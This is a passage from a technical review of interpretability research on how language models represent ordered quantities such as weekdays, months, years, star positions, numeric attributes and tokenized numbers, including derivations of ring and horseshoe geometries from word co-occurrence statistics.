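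The evidence favours seven states in a circle over a continuous ring, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. The sensitivity results are suggestive, but the tests of time, uncertainty and ordinary text are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what low sensitivity means. The days are still in order around the circle, and Engels and colleagues found that models use this circular arrangement in calendar arithmetic. Seven spokes of varying length, with one direction for each day, are close to the original linear hypothesis, except that neighbouring directions are more alike than distant ones.

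### The same test on hues, ages and years

Weekdays were likely to produce this result, because there are only seven of them and each has its own name. Gupta and colleagues make this point and leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work. The months might well behave like the weekdays. The ring of 365 dates is different. Each of its points has its own name, such as "14th March", so a test there would have to look between consecutive days.

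Hues allow a much fairer test of continuity, since there are colour codes between the named hues. FF4000, for instance, is halfway in hue between pure red, FF0000, and the orange FF8000. A researcher could leave out one of the hue bands that Bhalla and colleagues used for steering, draw the curve across the gap, and check whether prompts from the missing band land on it. Steering at an early layer would then show whether the effects change gradually. Fairly even sensitivity would suggest a continuous loop, while dips only at hues with common names, such as red and orange, would make the loop resemble the weekday ring.

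*The Shape of Beliefs* applies a similar idea to a mean, which can take any value. It constructs a probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, either by averaging them or by following an arc from one to the other. If the two probes have equal length, the midpoints from both methods have the same direction and differ only in length, so they are little help in telling whether the underlying path bends. Comparing them with a real probe for 350 could still show whether the model represents 350 between 300 and 400.

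The 91 centroids for ages 10 to 100 are close together. Leaving out age 37 and predicting its position from 36 and 38 would test whether the curve is smooth at that scale. A dip in sensitivity at every whole number would mean less for ages than for weekdays, because a model with 91 closely spaced states could represent age accurately enough for nearly any purpose. The gaps would matter only for inputs such as "thirty-six and a half".

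The main uncertainty about years is whether the states are decades or something finer. Modell's steering of release dates is better evidence of graded effects than smooth steering at layer 28, because his interventions worked best well before the output. A stricter test would move a song's activation from 1965 to 1975 in equal steps. If the predicted year stayed in the middle of the 1960s and then jumped to the middle of the 1970s, the curve would connect separate decades. If it rose by about a year at a time, the model would have a usable scale of years, even if there were nothing between one year and the next.

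## How word statistics produce curves, rings and maps

Rings of months and arcs of years appear in language models of very different sizes and designs, and also in the fixed vectors of older word embeddings, which have no layers. The text they learn from is what these systems have in common. Karkada and colleagues trace the shapes to a pattern in that text, where the names of two months, years or places tend to appear near each other more often the closer the two are in time or space.

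### From word counts to vectors

Let P(i) be the probability that a word picked at random from a large text is i, and P(i, j) the probability that a random pair of nearby words is i and j. If the two words were unrelated, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

It is 0 for unrelated words, positive for words that appear together more often than chance would produce, and negative for words that do so less often. For two words that never appear together, PMI is minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a close substitute that stays between −2 and 2:

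M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

If "January" and "February" appear together three times as often as chance would produce, their PMI is 1.10 and M is 1.

Methods such as word2vec train word vectors by pulling together the vectors of words that appear together and pushing the others apart. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that this is roughly the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The best choice comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, and multiplying it by M only rescales it by a factor λ, called its eigenvalue. Each of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, multiplied by √λ, gives the words' coordinates along one axis.

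If the embedding has enough dimensions, the dot products between the month vectors match the 12-by-12 block of M for the months. The principal components of the month vectors are then the eigenvectors of that block, so the shape the vectors form depends only on how often the months appear together.

### Why months form a ring

If each entry of M depends only on the gap between two months, counted the shorter way round the year, we can write it as C(gap). January and February then have the same entry, C(1), as December and January. Each row of M is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves whatever the function C is.

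To see why, number the months m = 0 to 11 and try the list cos(2πnm/12), where n is the number of cycles in a year. Row m of the table turns this list into

Σ C(g) cos(2πn(m + g)/12)

where g runs over all the gaps, forwards and backwards. The formula for the cosine of a sum splits each term into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The gaps g and −g have the same C but opposite sines, so the sine products cancel. This leaves

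[Σ C(g) cos(2πng/12)] × cos(2πnm/12)

which is the original list times a constant. The list is therefore an eigenvector, and the constant is its eigenvalue λₙ. The same steps work for the sine wave with n cycles, which has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs.

If C falls off exponentially with the gap, slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The first two principal components are then the cosine and sine with one cycle a year, which put the twelve months at equal steps around a circle. The next two have two cycles a year. Their cosine is high in January and July and low in April and October, so adding it as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle. Faster waves add finer ripples. The same pattern appears in the toy calculation with 150 points around a circle that Gurnee and colleagues compared with Haiku's character counts.

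We can calculate how much each pair contributes for an idealised ring of many equally spaced words, at positions x from −1 to 1 with the two ends joined. If C falls as e^(−|x|/σ), with a smaller term added for each further trip around the ring, the squared amplitude of pair n is 2σ/(1 + σ²n²π²). With σ = 1, this is 2/(1 + n²π²).

| Cycles around the ring | Squared amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
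| 1 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% |
| 4 or more | 0.057 | 18% |

These figures are only an illustration, since σ = 1 doesn't come from any real text. With twelve words instead of many, the first three shares would be 61%, 17% and 9%. A larger σ makes co-occurrence fall more slowly and increases the circle's share of the variance. With many words, though, that share can't exceed 6/π², or about 61%, so a flat plot of such a ring would always leave out more than a third of the variance.

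### Years and states

Years don't wrap around, so their table isn't circulant, although every pair of years with the same gap still has the same entry. When C is exponential, the eigenvectors are still waves. In the limit of very many years, the table becomes a function of x and each eigenvector becomes a function φ(x). Differentiating the eigenvector equation twice gives φ″ = −k²φ, apart from a constant, and only sines and cosines satisfy this. The ends of the sequence determine the possible frequencies k, which for the sine waves must satisfy tan k = −σk.

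With σ = 1 and years from x = −1 to 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x) and the second to cos(3.29x) minus a constant. Without the constant and the scaling, the first year is at (−0.90, −0.99), the middle year at (0, 1) and the last year at (0.90, −0.99). The years at x = ±0.77 are furthest to the left and right, so the tips of the arc turn slightly inwards, as on a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) had already derived sine and cosine waves from an exponential function of distance.

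Places have two coordinates, so each wave also has a direction. On an evenly spaced grid, the slowest waves change gradually from one side of the grid to the other. A west-to-east wave and a south-to-north wave together give a rough map. Karkada and colleagues found that this map reproduces the centre of the grid well but distorts the edges, much as the line of years bends at its ends.

US states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula gives their waves. The team made a table in which the co-occurrence of two states fell exponentially with the distance between their centres, using the 48 contiguous states, and calculated its eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors vary slowly across the country and resemble the leading components of the state names in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B. The team chose the table's two constants by eye, but the patterns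 barely depend on them.

### How many components a probe needs

The waves also help to explain why linear probes read dates and coordinates so well. A probe on the first r components can only add up r waves, so it has to build the straight line f(x) = x out of them. Its error is the part of the line that would need faster waves. For equally spaced words in D dimensions, with joined ends and slower waves ranked first, Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe satisfies

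ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

in the limit of many words. Here ε² is the squared error as a share of the total variance, so R² on the fitted words is 1 − ε². V is 2 for a single coordinate and π for two. As r grows, the bound falls roughly as r^(−1/D), so halving it takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. With 20 components, the bound guarantees an R² of at least 0.94 for a date and 0.67 for a place. With 100 components, the figure for a place rises to 0.88. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components put names roughly in order, while accurate coordinates needed many more.

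With σ = 1, a probe on only the first component of the horseshoe of years would reach an R² of 0.95, which is better than the bound. The R² is this high because sin(2.03x) is close to a straight line over most of its range.

The bound doesn't cover words outside the probe's training set. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the word vectors for 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. As the number of components approached 60, the training error fell to zero but the test error rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this peak in the test error.

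### Checking the counts

Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, giving closer pairs more weight. For both months and years, M depended mostly on the gap and fell roughly exponentially as the gap grew. The team estimated σ from these counts and used it to predict the curves the word vectors should form. The predictions closely matched the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves. They also did so for all 365 calendar dates, once the team treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. The predicted overall size was usually wrong, partly because the simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in real text about half are negative.

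*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) also supports the month result, using a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average value of M for each gap predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month names were in random order.

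Both teams computed their vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, without running word2vec. If M is nearly circulant, it follows mathematically that the vectors form a ring. The results are therefore good evidence about the regularity of text, but the link between text and trained vectors still depends on the earlier result about word2vec.

### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring of months comes entirely from phrases such as "January and February", since texts often list months in order. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. This made the month block of M zero but left the other entries for the 25,000 words unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a ring in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted month-to-month values.

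The information must therefore come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. In the team's model of this effect, word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year makes their PMI a function of tᵢ − tⱼ alone. The table for all seasonal words is then circulant, with the months as just a few of its rows. As the number of seasonal words grows, so do the eigenvalues of the yearly waves, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries. The slowest waves therefore survive.

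The ring survives only because the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are words. Its vectors therefore have to follow the broad seasonal pattern, which restores the values missing from the month block. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the block's zeros exactly, and the ring would disappear.

Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not. The team had chosen the seasonal words for their clear relation to the month vectors, so it's unsurprising that they worked. The comparison doesn't show how much of the ring in ordinary embeddings depends on such words.

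The test also edited a table of counts rather than the text. A sentence about skiing in January and February no longer linked the two months directly, but it still linked each month to skiing. A stricter test would delete every sentence that mentions two months and retrain. Word analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen have been tested in a similar way, and *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that they persist even after all the word pairs involved are removed from the training text.

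Some words similarly help to locate places. Barenholtz found that "dengue" and "coconut", for example, were closer to the names of warm cities than to those of cooler ones. In his larger sample, a place name's similarity to a single common word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with the place's latitude or longitude.

### Correlated words in superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found a month ring in a different kind of network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Each input f records which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, as a list of ones and zeros. The network has one vector wᵢ for each word and adds up the vectors of the words present. It restores the entry for word i by calculating

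|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

and replacing any negative result with zero. The sum runs over all the other words, and b is a learned constant.

That sum can help the network when words tend to occur together, although the usual account of superposition treats it as interference that the network should keep small. If "December" is in the text, a positive dot product with "Christmas" raises the restored value for "Christmas", which is probably there too. In an extreme case, the network hardly restored "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the real passages that contained it.

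With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the month vectors formed a ring, and a linear decoder could restore the months with an R² of 0.98. As the number of dimensions grew, the month vectors moved towards right angles to one another and the ring faded, while the Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. The shape therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on the statistics of the text. Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, by contrast, keep the ring at any size as long as the month counts are intact. Their vectors have to reproduce the co-occurrence of words, whereas the autoencoder has to restore the words themselves and can do that perfectly with one dimension for each word.

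The same paper shows that a map can form without any correlation between inputs. A small network learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no co-occurrence pattern to copy. A linear probe on the city vectors still predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%. The network built a map because its task required one, so a map in a language model could come from either the task or word co-occurrence, and its shape alone doesn't show which.

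Geometry can also form when contexts share no next word. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on a toy language in which an input such as "dark red, small circle" had one correct continuation, "red circle". Early in training, the models gave similar representations to inputs with the same colour or shape, although their continuations were unrelated. With longer training, the larger models moved towards placing all eight continuations equally far apart. The early similarity can't have come from shared continuations, but it could still have come from word statistics, because the inputs had words in common.

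### From fixed vectors to language models

The theory's predictions match some patterns in large language models, but the theory has not been proved for them. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B one prompt wording for each quantity, such as "The month of the year is January", and compared plots of its activations with their predictions. The months formed a ring and the years an open, rippled curve. The activations also had patterns that the theory doesn't predict. Gemma's input splits years into single digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. Its strongest component for the states picked out names made of two tokens, such as "West Virginia", and the team left that component out of the comparison.

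A theory of fixed vectors leaves out the effect of context, and "May" is the clearest example. Because the word is also a common verb, its word vector lies away from the ring, and Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they calculated the principal components. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed out of place in every layer, but when the prompt said that it was a month, it moved towards its proper place through successive layers. A fixed table of co-occurrences can't produce this movement, which depends on context.

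Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much simple counts can explain about a language model's activations. They predicted the average activation of each of 1,000 common tokens at every layer, using the model's own weights but replacing attention with a fixed table of links between tokens. They scored the predictions by their average cosine similarity to the true averages.

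| Table in place of attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No other tokens | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. However, most of the score doesn't depend on other tokens, and co-occurrence adds only about a third of what average attention adds in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-2. The input vectors may already reflect co-occurrence, so this comparison doesn't measure its whole influence. Simple statistics seem to matter most at the start of training. For roughly the first 100 steps, Adler and colleagues could replace the attention in Pythia models with averages that ignore word order without making predictions worse. Later in training, the same replacement made predictions increasingly worse.

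### A sphere of stars

The night sky is a useful test because the theory predicts a sphere rather than a ring or a flat map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit to the leading components predicted the positions on the celestial sphere of objects left out of the fit. At the best layers, R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees.

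Storan and colleagues extended the theory to find out whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the first three components should form a sphere, and the next ones should be faster waves over its surface. Five of the seven models showed this order. In Mistral Large 2, the angle alone accounted for only about half of the variation in similarity between pairs of objects.

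The evidence from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was most clearly related to closeness in the sky, a selection that favours the theory. Vectors from these books matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. In the Wikipedia sample, which is about 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position, so the sphere would have to come from a particular kind of text.

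The sphere's prominence also depends on the prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked about other things, such as an object's age or discovery, the sphere almost vanished from the leading components. The training text was the same in both cases, so its statistics alone can't determine which arrangement is prominent in a given prompt.

### Uneven spacing and special values

The exact formulas apply only when the values are equally spaced and none stands out from the rest. Months nearly meet these conditions, except for "May". The two world wars produce visible kinks in the curve of word vectors for years, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The kinks are small, and the curve keeps its overall shape.

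GPT-2's curve of years is a more serious mismatch because its recent decades are stretched out. If similarity depended only on the gap between years, the decades would be evenly spaced. Writers may distinguish more finely between recent years, which would make co-occurrence depend on the date as well as the gap. The Wikipedia counts aren't enough to settle this, since GPT-2 was trained on other web pages.

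If C is exponential, so that vectors of length 1 have similarity e^(−d/σ), the squared distance between close neighbours is about 2d/σ. Making the gap between two values four times as long then only doubles the distance between their vectors. This conflicts with the assumption in Modell and colleagues' theorem on path length that similarity changes smoothly with d². The conflict disappears if only the slower waves are kept, because the curve is then smooth. Results on distance may therefore depend on how many components a researcher keeps.

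Explaining other kinds of words requires other patterns of co-occurrence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Most families of words have no obvious regularity of this kind, and Storan and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't apply to those families.

Even where the theory fits, it predicts only the positions of named values. The formula for the ring can be evaluated halfway between January and February, but the table behind it has twelve rows, none for that point. Taking the limit of many words adds more named values, as replacing the months with 365 dates does, without filling the gaps between them. For weekdays, if their co-occurrence depends only on the gap between them, the theory predicts seven points in a circle, whether a model treats them as positions on a continuous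 ring or, as Gupta and colleagues found, as seven separate spokes.

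## Numeric attributes of people, places and things

A numeric attribute is a number that a model has to recall for a named person, place or thing, such as a birth year, population or elevation. The coordinates and release dates that earlier probes predicted are also numeric attributes. Months and years differ in that their names appear in text, so word co-occurrence can put them in order.

An attribute has a monotonic direction if moving an activation along one fixed direction always increases the number. Equal steps along that direction needn't increase it by equal amounts. If a model represents population by its logarithm, for example, the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as the distance from 1 million to 10 million. A curved manifold can also have a monotonic direction, as the helix of temperatures does.

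### Finding a direction and editing along it

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, define the idea through three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j. Their activations must satisfy

x_i − x_j = α_ij u and x_h − x_j = α_hj u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0

where u is the same direction for all entities. Read strictly, this is too demanding, because two people differ in more than their birth years and so do their activations. The experiments test a weaker claim, that adding more of u to an activation makes the model give a larger number.

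Heinzerling and Inui found u with partial least squares (PLS) regression. Unlike PCA, PLS finds directions along which the activations vary together with the target. The first direction is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by how far that entity's value lies above or below the average. PLS finds each later direction by repeating this step on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

For each of six attributes, Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 well-known entities from the database Wikidata and recorded the activation at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The target was the number the model gave when asked, correct or not. All four models were decoders, which write text one token at a time. The table gives the best R² for each, and the number of PLS directions Llama 2 13B needed to reach 95% of its best score.

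| Attribute | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Directions, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Population | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 2 |

Needing four directions for birth years doesn't mean the years lie on a curve. The first PLS direction picks up anything that varies with birth year, such as a person's profession, and later directions may only correct for this.

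Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of each direction to the activations, in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. Edits along the fifth PLS direction raised its answer in steps from 1880 to 2012. The first direction worked less well, although it is most closely related to birth year. As the edit towards earlier years grew, the answer went from 1902 to 1882, then to 1619, then back up to 1888. When the model was asked for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, edits one way lowered its answer from 40,000 to 12,000, and edits the other way raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumps to numbers common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

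Across 100 new entities per attribute, the average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number the model gave was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, although elevation was by far the hardest attribute to predict. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much the number changes at each step, and a high correlation doesn't require the model to know any particular town's elevation. A direction that meant "larger number" for any attribute could produce the same result.

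### Good predictors that do not steer

A direction can predict an attribute well and have no effect on the output at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. In a ridge regression on n examples, the weight on each principal component is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are 8,000 people, with birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year gets a weight of 0.25 when there is no penalty. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 will still have a correlation of about 0.011 by chance, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. The probe then points mostly along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. With λ = 10,000, the two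 weights become 0.19 and 0.0001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on 8,000 names in Llama-2-7B, with prompts that ended "was born in 19". They copied one person's position along the probe's direction to another person, then compared the decade the model predicted with the first person's true decade. The squared error was 13.7 both without a swap and after a swap along the unpenalised probe, but fell to 7.1 with the ridge probe. A direction trained to make the swap work reached 6.4. The unpenalised probe had fitted its training data much better than the ridge probe but did worse on held-out names, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem here. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, however, the unpenalised probe predicted even held-out data better than the ridge probe, and still had almost no effect on the output.

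Even the direction trained for swapping removed only about half of the error. The rest may remain because the year extends over several dimensions, as it would on a curve, because later layers take the year from another token, or because the model never learned some of the birth years.

### Comparing two entities

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked whether models also use such directions to compare entities, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They kept only entities whose values the model could give correctly. With the best prompts, Llama 3 8B answered about 75% of comparisons of birth or death years correctly, but only 56% of comparisons of latitude, where guessing would give about 50%. PLS with five directions predicted each of the three attributes with an R² above 0.8.

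El-Shangiti and colleagues then shifted the activation at the end of the second name along the first PLS direction. This changed more yes-or-no answers than shifting it in a random direction, but only in the first half of the layers. Results for birth years were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For latitude, the advantage over random directions was small, which is hard to interpret because the model could barely do the task. They counted every changed answer, so their results show that the direction affects the comparison, but not that a later birth year made the model answer as if the person were younger.

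### One magnitude axis or several

Heinzerling and Inui's edits also changed answers about attributes they hadn't targeted. The average rank correlation was 0.65 for the targeted attribute and 0.53 for the others in Llama 2 7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in Llama 2 13B. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general scale from small to large and translate it into years or metres depending on the question, while the larger model also has more specific directions. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later.

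In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a shared scale more directly in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. They fitted PLS probes to prompts about one attribute and applied them to prompts about another, using 402 people and 777 places. In some cases, a probe for one attribute predicted another more accurately than the real correlation between the two would allow. The probe for the year a person started work predicted birth years better than the probe for birth years did.

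To separate such overlap from real correlations, the team used partial correlation. For a prediction P and two attributes A and B, it is

r(P, A | B) = [r(P, A) − r(P, B) r(A, B)] / √[(1 − r(P, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)]

In Wikidata, the area and population of places have a correlation of 0.57. A probe that detects only population, and correlates with it at 0.8, would therefore also correlate with area at about 0.46. Its partial correlation with area, controlling for population, would be 0.

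In Llama 3.1 8B, the area probe's predictions on questions about population had a partial correlation of more than 0.4 with population. The population probe's predictions on questions about area had a partial correlation of less than 0.3 with area. If a single axis represented whichever number the question asked for, the two figures should be more alike. Takagi and colleagues conclude that population dominates area in an overlapping subspace, and they found no single subspace that worked for every attribute.

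*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) reports separate axes for different ordered sequences. The language-model part of the study uses Qwen2.5-1.5B and covers ten digits, twelve months and a short list of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". Singh fitted a linear probe for rank to each list and compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarities were between −0.2 and 0.2 at every layer.

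So few items can't show whether the digits and adjectives share an axis. Suppose two lists of ten items do share one, with steps of 0.05 along it, and each item also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the axis and to every other item's component. The smallest-weight probes that fit each list exactly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.17, because most of their weight would go to the individual items' components. Two lists can therefore share an axis even if their probes are nearly perpendicular. A better test would be to move a digit's activation along the adjectives' direction and check whether the model treats it as a larger number, but Singh leaves interventions to later work.

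The sample size also affects the claims about order. Singh calls the size adjectives the tightest ordering, but also writes that the digits come out most cleanly and the adjectives only moderately well. The correlation between a month's rank and its position along a component was 0.41, and Singh attributes this low figure to the months forming a ring. But twelve items in random order would typically give a correlation of about 0.4 on the best of three components, while an evenly spaced ring filling two of those components would give at least 0.56.

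Units also complicate the idea that models represent magnitude on a single axis. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that activations for different amounts in the same unit were more alike than activations for equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that, for metric lengths, interventions on the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units controlled the model's comparisons better than interventions on each quantity's overall logarithmic size. The evidence so far favours partly overlapping scales over a single axis.

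### A curve or a second attribute

Few studies have tested whether a numeric attribute follows a curve. The best-studied case is Modell's release dates, where a straight line might have steered the model equally well. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for curves in how Llama-3.1-70B represents the first 50 chemical elements. They gave each element a position on a spiral, (cos θ, sin θ, r), where r is its atomic number and the angle θ is set by its column in the periodic table. They fitted a linear map between activations and these positions, used it to predict the activation of an element they had left out, and inserted the prediction at layer 20. More than 70% of the atomic numbers the model then gave were within 2 of the correct one. Spirals with shuffled atomic numbers or angles did poorly.

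But the spiral combines two attributes. If the model represents atomic number on a straight line and the column on a ring in other dimensions, their sum traces a spiral from element to element, even though atomic number itself isn't curved. Lei and Cooper also found that in the early and middle layers, probes could predict an element's column as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about the column. The model therefore seems to recall related attributes together, which could make one attribute's line look bent. For birth years and populations, there is good evidence that the representations are ordered and some evidence that they affect the output, but hardly any on whether they are curved. None of these experiments used an SAE, so they don't show whether narrow features tile an attribute's range.

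### Skewed scales, region and fame

Populations vary so widely that R² can be misleading. Suppose a sample contains 99 towns of 50,000 people and one country of a billion. A probe that predicts the country's population correctly but predicts a million for every town has an R² above 0.999, although 99 of its 100 predictions are 20 times too high. On a logarithmic scale, the same predictions have an R² far below 0. Ten random places from Heinzerling and Inui's population data include Plön, a German town of 8,914 people, and Tripura, an Indian state of 3.7 million. A probe could therefore do fairly well just by distinguishing towns from states, and the jumps in Zittau's population might be changes from one kind of place to another.

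Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, fitted ridge probes to Llama 3 8B's activations for 3,142 US counties and always tested them on states left out of the probes' training data. They used logarithms for skewed quantities and scored the predictions by rank. For population, the model's written answers were about as good as the probe's predictions or better, and they were exactly right for many counties, especially large ones. For less familiar statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the written answers were much worse than the probe's predictions. The written answers also clustered on a few values for most variables.

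The probe does better than the written answers on obscure statistics, which suggests that it often estimates the number from related facts, such as a county's income or region, rather than detecting a figure the model has memorised. Region can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also ranked counties better than the written answers did within most of the larger states, for every variable tested there except population.

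Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Larger towns appear more often in text, so a direction that tracks how familiar a name is would also predict population. Heinzerling and Inui chose well-known entities, and El-Shangiti and colleagues dropped those the model had no information about, so neither study shows how models represent obscure people and places. Takagi and colleagues' partial correlation could separate population from fame if it controlled for how often each name appears in the training text.

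## Written numbers, which split into digits and magnitude

A model has to recall a birth year or a population, but a written number such as 47 is already in the prompt. Turning it into a quantity can still be difficult, because the model receives the number as tokens, and different models split the same number in different places.

### How tokenizers cut numerals

*TokSuite* (2025) distinguishes four ways to tokenize numbers. A tokenizer can make every digit a token, split a number into groups of up to three digits, separate the number from the surrounding text and let the training data determine how to split it, or have no special rule for numbers. Early Llama models and Qwen use single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Claude models also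 seem to use groups of three. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the token counts for two Claude models rose at the first digit of a number and at every third digit after that.

Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 1234 into 123 and 4, but 123456 into 123 and 456, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in one number and 123,000 in the other. As *IGC* (2025) points out, a digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right by adding commas to numbers, which improved the models' arithmetic considerably.

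Numbers with close values can also look very different. The numbers 199 and 200 differ by half a percent but share no digits, whereas 199 and 299 differ in only one digit. Llama 3 has a single token for each of the three, so it has to learn both kinds of closeness from text. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' judgements of how similar two numbers are reflect a blend of both kinds, measured as the number of characters that have to change and the difference on a logarithmic scale.

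### What makes a representation fragmented

A representation of a quantity is fragmented if a probe can recover the value but the values do not lie in order along a single curve. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) uses "fragmented" to describe a code made of individual digits.

If a model gives each digit of a three-digit number its own ring of radius 1, with the three rings at right angles, the positions on the three rings identify every number exactly. Adjacent digits on a ring, including 9 and 0, are 0.62 apart, so 199 is 0.62 from 198, 189 and 299. It is 1.07 from 200, because all three digits move by one step, and eighteen other numbers are closer to 199 than 200 is. A line drawn through the numbers in order would repeatedly pass near points with quite different values.

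Researchers have proposed three main codes for numbers. The first has a separate ring for each digit. The second combines a straight line with rings that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The third is a compressed line, on which equal ratios between numbers cover equal distances. The table shows where each code puts three numbers, with positions on rings given as angles.

| Code | 47 | 48 | 57 |
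|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rings (tens, units) | 144°, 252° | 144°, 288° | 180°, 252° |
| Rings with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 169° | 0°, 216°, 288°, 173° | 180°, 144°, 252°, 205° |
| Straight line | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| Logarithmic line | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.04 |

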